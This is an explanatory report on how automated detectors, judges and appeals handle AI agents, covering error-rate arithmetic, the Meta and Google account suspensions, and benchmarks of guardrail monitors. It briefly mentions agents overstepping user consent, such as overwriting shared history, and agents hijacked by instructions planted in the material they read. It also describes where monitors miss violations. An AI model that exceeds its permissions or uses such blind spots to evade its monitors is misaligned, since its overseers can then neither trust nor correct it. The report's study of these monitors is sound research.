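# False positives and enforcement costs in sanctioning AI agents

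## What is traded off when an AI agent is sanctioned automatically?

AI agents are software systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. They write code, answer customers, make purchases and read websites in volumes too large for human staff to monitor. Platforms and model providers therefore leave much of the enforcement to other software, which decides when an agent has broken a rule and often imposes the penalty too. That software punishes some agents that did nothing wrong and misses some that broke the rules. Economists of law enforcement have studied the same problem in courts and tax audits for decades, and much of their reasoning applies here.

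On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump protest group, during a national day of demonstrations. The page went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time for about 90 minutes (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, 2026). Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later its head of communications, Andy Stone, said instead that the cause was a tool from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026). The tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. An automated review about an hour after the suspension concluded that the account should have stayed up, but the organisers did not get full access back until 5:33 p.m.

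The Claude tool is the agent in this case, or something close to one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that repeatedly plan a step, act and observe the result. Stone did not say which tool it was, so outsiders cannot check whether it fits that definition. He also did not name its operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and gains or loses by what it does. The rule was, roughly, that accounts must not behave like abusive bots. Meta's security system was the detector, and the suspension was the sanction, a loss that an enforcer imposes because it believes it has found a violation. The size of a sanction is written S, and here it was about four hours without normal use of a main channel, on a day with nearly 3,000 events.

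The detector seems to have correctly identified the activity as automated, since software was reading Instagram at high speed. The suspension was wrong because Meta, on review, did not think this activity deserved one. As more people use agents to read for them, signs of automation become weaker evidence of misconduct.

### Two error rates and a threshold

When a detector inspects an action, it can flag a violation (a correct flag), let a violation through (a miss), flag a compliant action (a wrongful flag) or leave a compliant action alone (a correct pass). The true positive rate, t, is the share of inspected violations that the detector flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of inspected compliant actions that it flags. The inspection rate, a, is the share of all actions or agents that the detector examines. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), in which simulated agents sanction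 one another, uses the true and false positive rates to measure how well each mechanism sanctions violators and spares everyone else.

Many detectors produce a score, and the enforcer sanctions any action whose score reaches a chosen evidence threshold. If the enforcer lowers the threshold, it sanctions all the same actions as before plus some new ones. Because the scores of violations and compliant actions overlap, the new sanctions fall on some of each, so t and f rise together. Moving the threshold therefore only trades one kind of error for the other, and reducing both requires a better detector or more evidence.

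*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports results at two thresholds for a monitor that looks for tool calls in which an agent leaks information. At one threshold, the monitor caught 82% of the leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent had refused to leak. At a stricter threshold, it flagged only 0.1% of those calls but caught just 21% of the leaks. The test contained 38 leaking calls, so the catch rates are rough, but the difference between them is large.

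### Why most flags can be wrong

A sanctioned operator wants to know something that neither t nor f can answer, namely how likely it is that this particular flag was correct. That is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are violations. Writing the base rate as b:

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The fraction is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. For example, a platform might inspect 1,000,000 actions with a detector that seems accurate, with t = 95% and f = 2%.

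| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 950 |
| Misses | 500 | 50 |
| Wrongful flags | 19,800 | 19,980 |
| Correct passes | 970,200 | 979,020 |
| Precision | about 32% | about 4.5% |

The detector is identical in both columns. When 1% of actions are violations, it produces about two wrongful flags for every correct one. When 0.1% are violations, it produces 21. Compliant actions are so common that the 2% wrongly flagged outnumber the violations correctly flagged.

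Catching more violators barely improves precision. Raising t to 100% would lift it only from 32% to 34% in the first column. The false positive rate matters far more. For nine flags in ten to be correct, f would have to drop from 2% to about 0.1% in the first column and to about 0.01% in the second. Inspecting fewer actions at random does not change precision, because halving a halves both correct and wrongful flags. Inspecting the more suspicious actions first improves precision because violations are then more common among the inspected actions.

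The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested systems that look for agents an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the material they read. With attacks in 2% of sessions, one detector had a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates but attacks in half of the sessions, the formula gives a precision of about 80%. The difference matters because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in the published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. A platform that expects the precision reported in such an evaluation will find it much lower in its own traffic, and the platform probably does not know its own base rate.

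The risk of a wrongful suspension also grows with the number of actions, because a suspension applies to the whole agent or account. If every compliant action carries an independent 2% risk of a wrongful flag, an agent that takes 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one. In practice flags tend to cluster, which lowers the risk a little. For the leak monitor in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a nominal 5% flag rate per call would have produced at least one flag in about 69% of episodes if flags were independent, but the actual share was 59%. That may be tolerable when a flag sends one call to a reviewer, but it is disastrous when a flag shuts the agent down.

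### What the enforcer is weighing

An enforcer must balance the harm from violations it misses, the losses of agents it wrongly sanctions, the legitimate activity people give up for fear of a wrongful sanction (usually called chilling), and the cost of enforcement. That cost includes inspecting, reviewing flags, imposing sanctions and hearing appeals.

In February 2026, Google cut off users of Antigravity, its coding app, who had connected the app to an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that this traffic had "tremendously degraded the quality of service" for everyone else, which is the kind of harm a missed violation causes. The sanctions also harmed users. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that people on a $250-a-month plan lost access with no warning email, and Mohan conceded that some of them had not known about the rule.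 How many of the flags were wrongful is debatable. Google was blocking accounts whose traffic came mostly from outside the app, over 90% of it in many cases, so the detector probably identified the accounts it was meant to, but some users complained that the terms had never spelled out the rule. Google restored everyone's access on 27 February.

In November, there was a chilling effect on developers' use of Gemini, Google's AI model, after Google disabled a developer's whole account while he was trying to use Antigravity. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had made a mistake and that the ban had nothing to do with AI use. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how many developers nevertheless announced that they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts. One well-known programmer said he wouldn't consider a Google model again for months. None of these people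 had lost an account over this, but they were reacting to a risk they had read about and partly misunderstood.

Meta has been cutting its enforcement costs by replacing people with software. Wallace reports that by June 2026, language models handled about half of the review requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than the humans did. But when Brazil's electoral court pressed Meta over restrictions on presidential candidates, the measures Meta listed included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts. A company can manage that for two campaigns, but a human check of all 29,300 flags in the first column of the table above would take about 2,400 hours at five minutes each.

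Reducing one of these costs usually raises another, and the tradeoff can be quantified. Suppose the platform in the table adopts a stricter threshold, with t = 70% and f = 0.2% (invented but plausible figures). At a base rate of 1%, wrongful flags fall from 19,800 to 1,980 and misses rise from 500 to 3,000. The change spares 17,820 compliant actions but lets 2,500 more violations through, so it is worthwhile if a missed violation does less than about seven times the damage of a wrongful flag. At a base rate of 0.1%, the break-even figure is about 72 times. The threshold for a rule should therefore depend on how common the violation is as well as how serious it is, since spam does far less damage than emptying other people's bank accounts.

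This sum leaves out review costs, which would favour the stricter threshold because there are fewer flags to check. It also holds the number of violations fixed, which biases the result towards the stricter threshold, because some operators would notice that their chance of getting caught had dropped from 95% to 70%. Deterrence means the violations that agents or operators avoid because they expect a sanction, and in the economist Gary Becker's model it depends on both the chance and the size of the sanction. An enforcer that softens the sanction to make its mistakes less harmful therefore also weakens deterrence. According to Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, Google promises in its revised terms that users who break Antigravity's rules will lose access only to the coding tool and never to their whole Google account. This reduces the harm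 to users whom Google flags by mistake, but it also gives deliberate violators less to lose.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) combines several of these costs in one model. Honest applicants and cheats decide whether to apply, and a firm audits them. More auditing wrongly flags more honest applicants, but with too little, cheats apply. At some level of auditing, cheating is no longer worthwhile and the cheats stop applying. Beyond that level, extra audits can only affect honest applicants, and still more auditing makes qualified applicants stop applying too. Under the model's conditions, welfare, meaning everyone's total payoff net of harm and enforcement cost, is highest at exactly the level where the cheats stop applying. Papers in this field also use "agent welfare" to mean payoffs, without claiming that agents feel anything.

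Real cheats would not all quit at the same moment. In a simulation with varied applicants, the curve still had a single peak, but the firm's preferred level of auditing was higher than the level that was best for welfare. A plausible reason is that the people it wrongly accuses bear most of the harm. Platforms that police AI agents are in much the same position.

### Who pays

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several sanctions on agents: penalties in the reward an agent receives during training, limits on what it may do, and exclusion from taking part. With limits and exclusion, people bear the loss, though they may have done nothing themselves. The operator loses the service, and so do the users who relied on it, such as the No Kings supporters who could not open the page. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread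 on Google's developer forum, one user lost an account after an agent, OpenClaw, broke the rule. The user explained that OpenClaw had been running on a different company's model and "for some reason" fell back to Antigravity, a leftover from an old test.

Whether a sanction can deter an agent depends on how the agent is built. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, expects escalating sanctions to deter attentive operators and agents that carry memory from one session to the next. An agent without such memory cannot learn from a suspension, so the sanction only limits the damage it does. Deterring its operator instead requires knowing who that is, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out may be far from obvious from the logs.

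Penalties in training are different because they change how the agent behaves later. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment in which pricing agents learned by trial and error in a simulated market. To discourage collusion, a penalty cut an agent's reward whenever its price rose above the market average. But an agent can have a legitimate reason to charge more than average, and the penalty would still apply. The agent would then learn to keep its prices down, and nobody would appeal the penalty.

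## How accurate are automated detectors of agent violations?

The invented detector in the table above, with t = 95% and f = 2%, would be more accurate than most that researchers have tested on AI agents. Measured false positive rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, and the same detector can do well on one set of cases and badly on another. Accuracy depends heavily on how the detector works and how much of the agent's record it can read.

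### Rules, classifiers and judges

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as an instruction to refund an order to a particular card. The simplest kind of detector intercepts each call before it runs and checks it against a list of fixed rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an elaborate version for customer-service agents. Their software takes a snapshot of the customer database and keeps a log of earlier events. It allows a call only if some rule permits that type of action, every requirement holds (for instance, the customer owns the order and has confirmed this exact exchange) and no prohibition applies. If a fact it needs is missing, it denies the call. An agent cannot get past it by claiming that the customer agreed, because only the log and the database count as evidence.

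Rule-based checks are fast and cost almost nothing to run. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured one at 31 milliseconds and less than a hundredth of a cent per action. Most of the work is in writing the rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules to cover 43 tools, and corrected the drafts by hand. Rules also work poorly for open-ended tools. In one set of attack tests, 13% of the calls that LeanGuard blocked were blocked by default because they used tools, such as general command lines, whose effects the rules could not describe.

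A trained classifier instead learns from records already labelled safe or unsafe. Its developers adjust it until its output matches the labels. It then reads a new message, action or whole record and returns a label or score, usually with no explanation. Cong and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 took 96 milliseconds and cost $0.0002 per action. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a classifier took 26.8 milliseconds to check each action a web agent proposed, while the agent took 2.86 seconds to complete one. The classifier blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke the policy.

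Many of these classifiers learned to spot harmful text, but a harmful tool call may contain none. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three of them on pairs of records with identical messages and actions, where only the tool's description made one record unsafe. The classifiers' scores identified the unsafe record no better than chance. However, a simple statistical readout of the models' internal activity ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Jiao and Anderson then built a classifier that uses this internal activity directly.

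A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives a written policy or scoring guide along with the agent's record. Software converts the user's request, the tool calls and their results into text. The judge reasons about this text and gives a verdict, often with an explanation that a person can check. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had judges score records from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (severe harm) and counted scores of 3 or more as flags. GLM-5.2, the strongest of their four conventional judges, read about 6,100 tokens (word-sized chunks of text) per record and wrote about 1,900. It took a median of 33 seconds per verdict and cost an average of $0.015. JEV, a model that returns only scores and multiple-choice answers, took about one second and cost $0.0002.

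At those prices, judging a million records costs about $14,900 with GLM-5.2 and $195 with JEV. A platform can easily wait 33 seconds when deciding whether to suspend an account, but an agent that had to wait that long before every action would be nearly useless.

Working systems combine these methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the detector that decides whether the company's coding agent may act without asking its user. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files. The rest go to a language model that gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the case again, this time reasoning before it decides. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tools' output, which might contain an attacker's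 instructions. Without this information, it sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the one-word verdict alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the reasoning step cut this to 0.4%. But the reasoning step also released some real violations, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Cutting false positives by a factor of 21 while misses rise by a factor of 2.6 is worthwhile if violations are rare. However, 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and with the reasoning step it could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

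### How often they are wrong

Some violations are ordinary actions taken in the wrong circumstances. Publishing a sales promotion, for example, is a violation only if it lacks the required approval. Cong and colleagues wrote 100 such violations and paired each with a lawful case that ends in the same action. A judge that read only the final action caught 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and the relevant business records, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the lawful cases. Rules that examined one step at a time missed all 100 violations. These results show that changing a detector's threshold can't make up for missing facts. They don't measure how common such violations are, because Cong and colleagues designed the cases so that the last action would look innocent.

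*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors recognise when an agent has permission. Its 1,215 requests came from public examples of access-control systems, where the system's own software computes the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of the 767 lawful ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model meant to apply written policies, denied 174 of the lawful requests, or 23%. It refused one employee access to an expense she had submitted, because it missed the chain of permissions that connected her to it.

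Judges struggle more with long records of varied work. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 generated records of agents using tools, about half of them unsafe. GPT-5.4, which had the best combined score, caught 87% of the unsafe records, but only 69% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 40% of the safe records. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged hardly any records, but it caught only 4% of the unsafe ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, caught about 90% of the unsafe records, but only 47% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged nearly all the safe records too.

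| Test | Source of the labels | Detector | t | f | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues: 100 violations, 100 lawful twins | The authors, with a check by two annotators | GPT-4o-mini with full context | 96% | 6% | 94% |
| Jing and colleagues: 448 forbidden and 767 lawful requests | Access-control software | Qwen3.5-27B | 99.8% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Same requests | Same | GPT-OSS Safeguard | at least 96% | 23% | about 71% |
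| Li and colleagues: 497 unsafe and 503 safe records | Planned in advance, then audited by five reviewers | GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% | 69% |
| Same records | Same | Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 0.6% | 86% |
| Wang and Gao, MCPHunt collection: 797 unsafe and 2,818 safe records | Revised by the authors | JEV | 69% | 17% | 55% |
| Same records | Same | GLM-5.2 | 31% | 2% | 80% |
| Anthropic: 52 violations, 10,000 staff tool calls | Staff denials and later flags, for the violations | Two-step check | 83% | 0.4% | not measured |

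GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and GPT-4o-mini is much older, so newer models would probably do better. But judges make mistakes even on the simpler question of whether an agent finished its task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that they misclassified 9% to 24% of records of agents operating phones. When developers use such verdicts as rewards or penalties in training, the agent also learns from the errors.

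### How much legitimate work is lost

A false positive rate measures how often a detector wrongly flags actions, but operators care about whether the agent completes its task. A blocked agent can sometimes complete it another way. Customer-service agents completed 72.7% of their tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% when LeanGuard simply refused a call. They completed 70.9% when it also told them which rule they had broken and gave a hint.

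The losses were far greater in a second test, where Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. Successful direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of the tasks required changing something. The telecoms tasks didn't, and completion there did not fall. The detector applied its rules correctly throughout, so an enforcer who checked only for that would find no errors.

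Agents also differ in how well they recover from being blocked. *SkillGuard* (2026), which denies any action its permission list does not cover, reduced completion of benign tasks by 6.5% overall. The entire drop came from OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI completed as many tasks as before. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned rules to a coding agent. Reviewers compared 300 runs with and without the rules and found 129 that had become safer and 55 in which the agent left legitimate work undone. The main remaining problem was that the agent tended to give up on feasible work after a rule stopped it.

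Some wrongful blocks result from unreadable output rather than a judgement about the action. Jing and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fill in a structured form before giving its verdict. In 117 to 124 of 160 cases, the software could not read the form and so blocked the action. Many of these failures would appear as successes in statistics on prevented violations. Forcing the output into the right format fixed the problem. Compared with asking the model only for a decision, the repaired form allowed some lawful requests that had failed but, in five of six runs, blocked others that had gone through.

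### Why a good score may not carry over

ATBench is split almost evenly between safe and unsafe records, so precision is higher on it than it would be where violations are rare. If GPT-5.4 kept the same error rates on traffic where 1% of records were violations, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

A detector's error rates also vary with the records it judges. Wang and Gao ran the same judges, with the same scoring guide and threshold, on four collections of records. JEV's false positive rates were 8%, 12%, 17% and 25%. GLM-5.2 caught 88% of violations in its best collection and 31% in its worst. Jiao and Anderson's classifier scored 86.2 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy when it was trained on examples from every benchmark in the test. When they withheld each benchmark from training in turn, the average score fell to 65.7. A platform is usually closer to the second case,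 because its users keep bringing new agents, tools and tasks.

Labels are another weak point. In a study by Jing and colleagues, three security experts independently labelled 200 permission scenarios and disagreed on 14 of them. After discussion, they overturned the initial majority in three. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked whether coding records showed decisions that a user ought to verify, and 6% to 8% of the labels remained without agreement after double review. The ATBench audit corrected the basic safe-or-unsafe label on only five of 1,000 records, but in a separate check people agreed on what the agent had done wrong only 67.3% of the time, which is a problem for a platform whose penalties depend on the type of violation.

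Small labelling errors matter most for the best detectors. If 0.5% of the records labelled "safe" are really violations, the measured false positive rate of a judge at 40% barely changes, but for a detector at 0.4%, the mislabelled records could outnumber the real false positives. Anthropic's post does not explain how the company determined which of its 10,000 staff tool calls were benign, so its 0.4% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests.

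Live traffic usually has no labels showing which actions were violations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software firm, include at least one block, and calls this evidence that the detector is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't show this on its own, because someone would have to check how many of the blocks were correct.

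The rule a detector must apply is often unclear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history. Tests also differ in how they treat consent. Under Wang and Gao's scoring guide, a user's approval does not make a harmful action safe, whereas Jing and colleagues treat valid permission as decisive. A judge tuned to one standard would therefore appear to make errors when tested against the other.

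Fixed rules can also be wrong, because someone has to translate the written policy into code. Two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the policy they came from, and 164 of the 1,702 customer-service calls it stopped broke only those two. These denials were correct according to the code, but an agent's operator who had read only the written policy would have had good reason to complain.

### What a second judge adds

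Requiring a second judge to agree before imposing a sanction can reduce false positives, but it helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each wrongly flag 2% of compliant actions and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.04% of compliant actions. Judges built on similar models may have learned similar criteria for misconduct, so both can wrongly flag an action that is lawful but unusual.

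*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much this matters in a text-classification test. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. For k judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

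Nine judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges also tended to make the same kind of mistake. The label "contradiction" accounted for about half of the confusions on those items, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the test.

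In the example with two judges, an error correlation of 0.4 raises the joint false positive rate from 0.04% to about 0.8%. The 990,000 compliant actions in the earlier table would then produce about 8,200 wrongful flags, instead of the 400 expected if the judges' errors were independent. The second judge is still worth having, because it removes more than half of the 19,800 wrongful flags that a single judge would produce.

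A second judge from a different company may still make many of the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 when choosing the better of two answers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more than mixing providers. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8.

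These correlations come from judging text, and the correlation could be quite different for agents' violations. One direct comparison comes from the permission test by Jing and colleagues, which let either Qwen3.5-27B or GPT-OSS Safeguard veto a request. Adding Safeguard blocked one more forbidden request but also 171 more lawful ones. The counts imply that the two models wrongly denied only about three of the same requests, roughly what chance would produce. This pair would therefore have worked very well if the system had denied a request only when both models objected. About three of the 767 lawful requests would have been denied, and at most 19 of the 448 forbidden ones would have been allowed.

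Wang and Gao propose a cheaper arrangement, in which JEV screens everything and a slower judge examines the suspicious cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the second judge would correct many mistakes. In its tests of grading against written criteria, language-model judges also made nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. Passing cases from one kind of model to the other brought only small gains.

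## What do appeals against automated moderation reveal about wrongful sanctions?

In live use, a platform often doesn't learn that it punished someone wrongly until that person complains. No public body collects such complaints for AI agents. Social media companies do report complaints about sanctions on posts and accounts, largely because European law requires it, and these reports cover more automated sanctions than any other public record.

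Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and send a copy to a public database. The user has six months to complain to the platform and can also go to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that online services must also publish moderation data at least once a year, and the largest platforms twice. Since early 2026, all these services have had to use a common machine-readable format.

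Automated moderation resembles the policing of agents in some ways. Software makes most decisions, violations are a small share of the traffic, and usually nobody reviews a case unless the sanctioned party appeals. But a post doesn't change, so a reviewer can normally see the same content the detector processed, while a reviewer of an agent's action may have no record of the earlier steps and permissions needed to judge it. People also tend to notice when their post disappears, whereas an operator with thousands of agents may not notice that one has stopped.

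### What the platforms report

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight large platforms' first reports in the common format with the database for the second half of 2025. The reports total about 794 million actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, while the database contains about 625 million. The gap is very large for some platforms. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 30 million such actions but entered only 170,000 in the database.

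The share of moderation decisions that are automated is just as uncertain. TikTok labelled 91% of its database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X supposedly handled them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled no database entry as fully automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

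Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

YouTube's rate is lower. YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos in a quarter that ended no later than early 2025, according to Google's *Appeals*. Creators appealed 482,453 of the removals, or 5.1%, and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, equal to 15% of the appeals and 0.8% of the removals. A senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal. The volume of removals has changed little since, with 20.7 million in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*.

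The outside bodies see far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform had not handed over the disputed content. Including these, it overturned 88% of the platforms' decisions. It overturned 59% of the 2,907 it could examine, but that figure includes many complaints that a platform had left a harmful post up. For posts that a platform had removed, the Centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions. One of these cases concerned a Czech photographer who had blurred a nude as Meta's rules require, complained in December 2025 and got the picture back in March.

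Suspended accounts are the closest match to suspended agents, but the Centre could review few of them. Users brought more than 5,000 eligible cases, and the Centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases. The Centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the user's profile text. It asks for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but that post might not be enough to judge the case if the platform suspended the account for a pattern of behaviour. Anyone reviewing a suspended agent would have the same difficulty.

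### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In January 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had been removing millions of pieces of content a day, and that one to two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta then narrowed some of its rules and relied less on automation for minor violations.

In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. This doesn't by itself show better judgement, because a company that removes three quarters less content makes three quarters fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate. SMEX, a digital rights group, adds that the new rules changed what Meta counts as a violation, which makes figures from before and after hard to compare.

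Precision is more informative because it does not change just because the number of removals does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% and 92%, respectively, by the end of June 2026. By Meta's own count, 8% to 9% of removals are still wrong, compared with the 10% to 20% that Kaplan suggested, which is an improvement but far less than a 75% cut.

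The third-quarter figures also put a rough upper limit on f. Meta removed less than 1% of the content people posted, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Since nearly all the content is compliant, f can't be much above 0.1%. That is lower than every false positive rate in the table of agent detectors above, but about one removal in ten was still a mistake. An f of 0.1% would mean about 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion posts, and Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter.

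Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Meta did not say how long the bug lasted or how many users it affected.

### Bans on users of AI models

AI companies publish much less, but Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. These are the closest public figures to sanctions on the operators of agents. The newest are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones are in its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later update.

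| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026 and appeals rose about as much, but the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Its detectors may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or the bans may have fallen on a different group of users. The totals don't show which of these happened.

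The totals also combine very different violations. Anthropic tells banned users that it may close an account for repeated misuse, for breaking the terms of service, or because someone created the account in an unsupported country. Closing many accounts in unsupported countries would change the totals but show nothing about how well Anthropic detects misuse. The totals don't show how many of the banned accounts were running agents.

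### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 items, users appeal 5% of the removals, and 40% of the appeals succeed. If the reviewers are always right, the appeals prove that 20,000 removals, or 2% of the total, were mistakes. The 950,000 removals that nobody appealed might include no mistakes or a great many. The overall error rate would be 40% only if those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

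The same statistics fit very different platforms, depending on how much readier people are to appeal when the platform has wronged them:

| Removals that were really wrong | Wronged users who appeal | Other sanctioned users who appeal | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 3.1% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 40% |
| 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The first row is unlikely, since there are always some people who don't appeal a mistaken sanction. The last row is also unlikely, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to expect an appeal to succeed. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the appeal records.

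The platforms' other figures suggest that overturn rates usually exaggerate the share of mistakes. Seven of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied reported a precision of 94% or more for their automated moderation. By their own account, then, at most 6% of those removals were wrong, far below the 30% of appealed decisions that platforms across the EU have reversed. The exception is YouTube, which reported a precision of about 86% for users' videos and posts. The implied 14% of mistaken removals is close to the 15% of appeals that succeeded in the earlier quarter. The two figures cover different places and periods, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that nobody can assume the unappealed removals are sound.

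Many people with a good case never appeal. Some don't know that they can, and others find the process too awkward. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell users about outside bodies, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaches the DSA. Someone who earns a living from an account also has more reason to persist than someone who has lost one comment. Organised groups can change the mix of cases too, and their submissions helped to make March 2026 the Centre's busiest month.

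An AI agent's operator could use software to appeal every sanction, deserved or not, with almost no effort. The appeal rate would then be a poor measure of how many operators believed the platform had made a mistake.

### When the reviewers are wrong

So far the example has assumed perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that they reverse 90% of wrongful sanctions and a quarter of correct ones. An overturn rate of 40% would then mean that only 23% of the appealed sanctions were wrongful. If they uphold every correct sanction and a third of the wrongful ones, the same overturn rate would mean that 60% were wrongful.

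A platform may also reverse a sanction that was correct on the evidence it had, because of new facts from the user, a change in the rule, or goodwill. Conversely, a reviewer who shares the detector's mistaken reading of a rule will uphold its errors. The correlated judges in the previous section had the same weakness.

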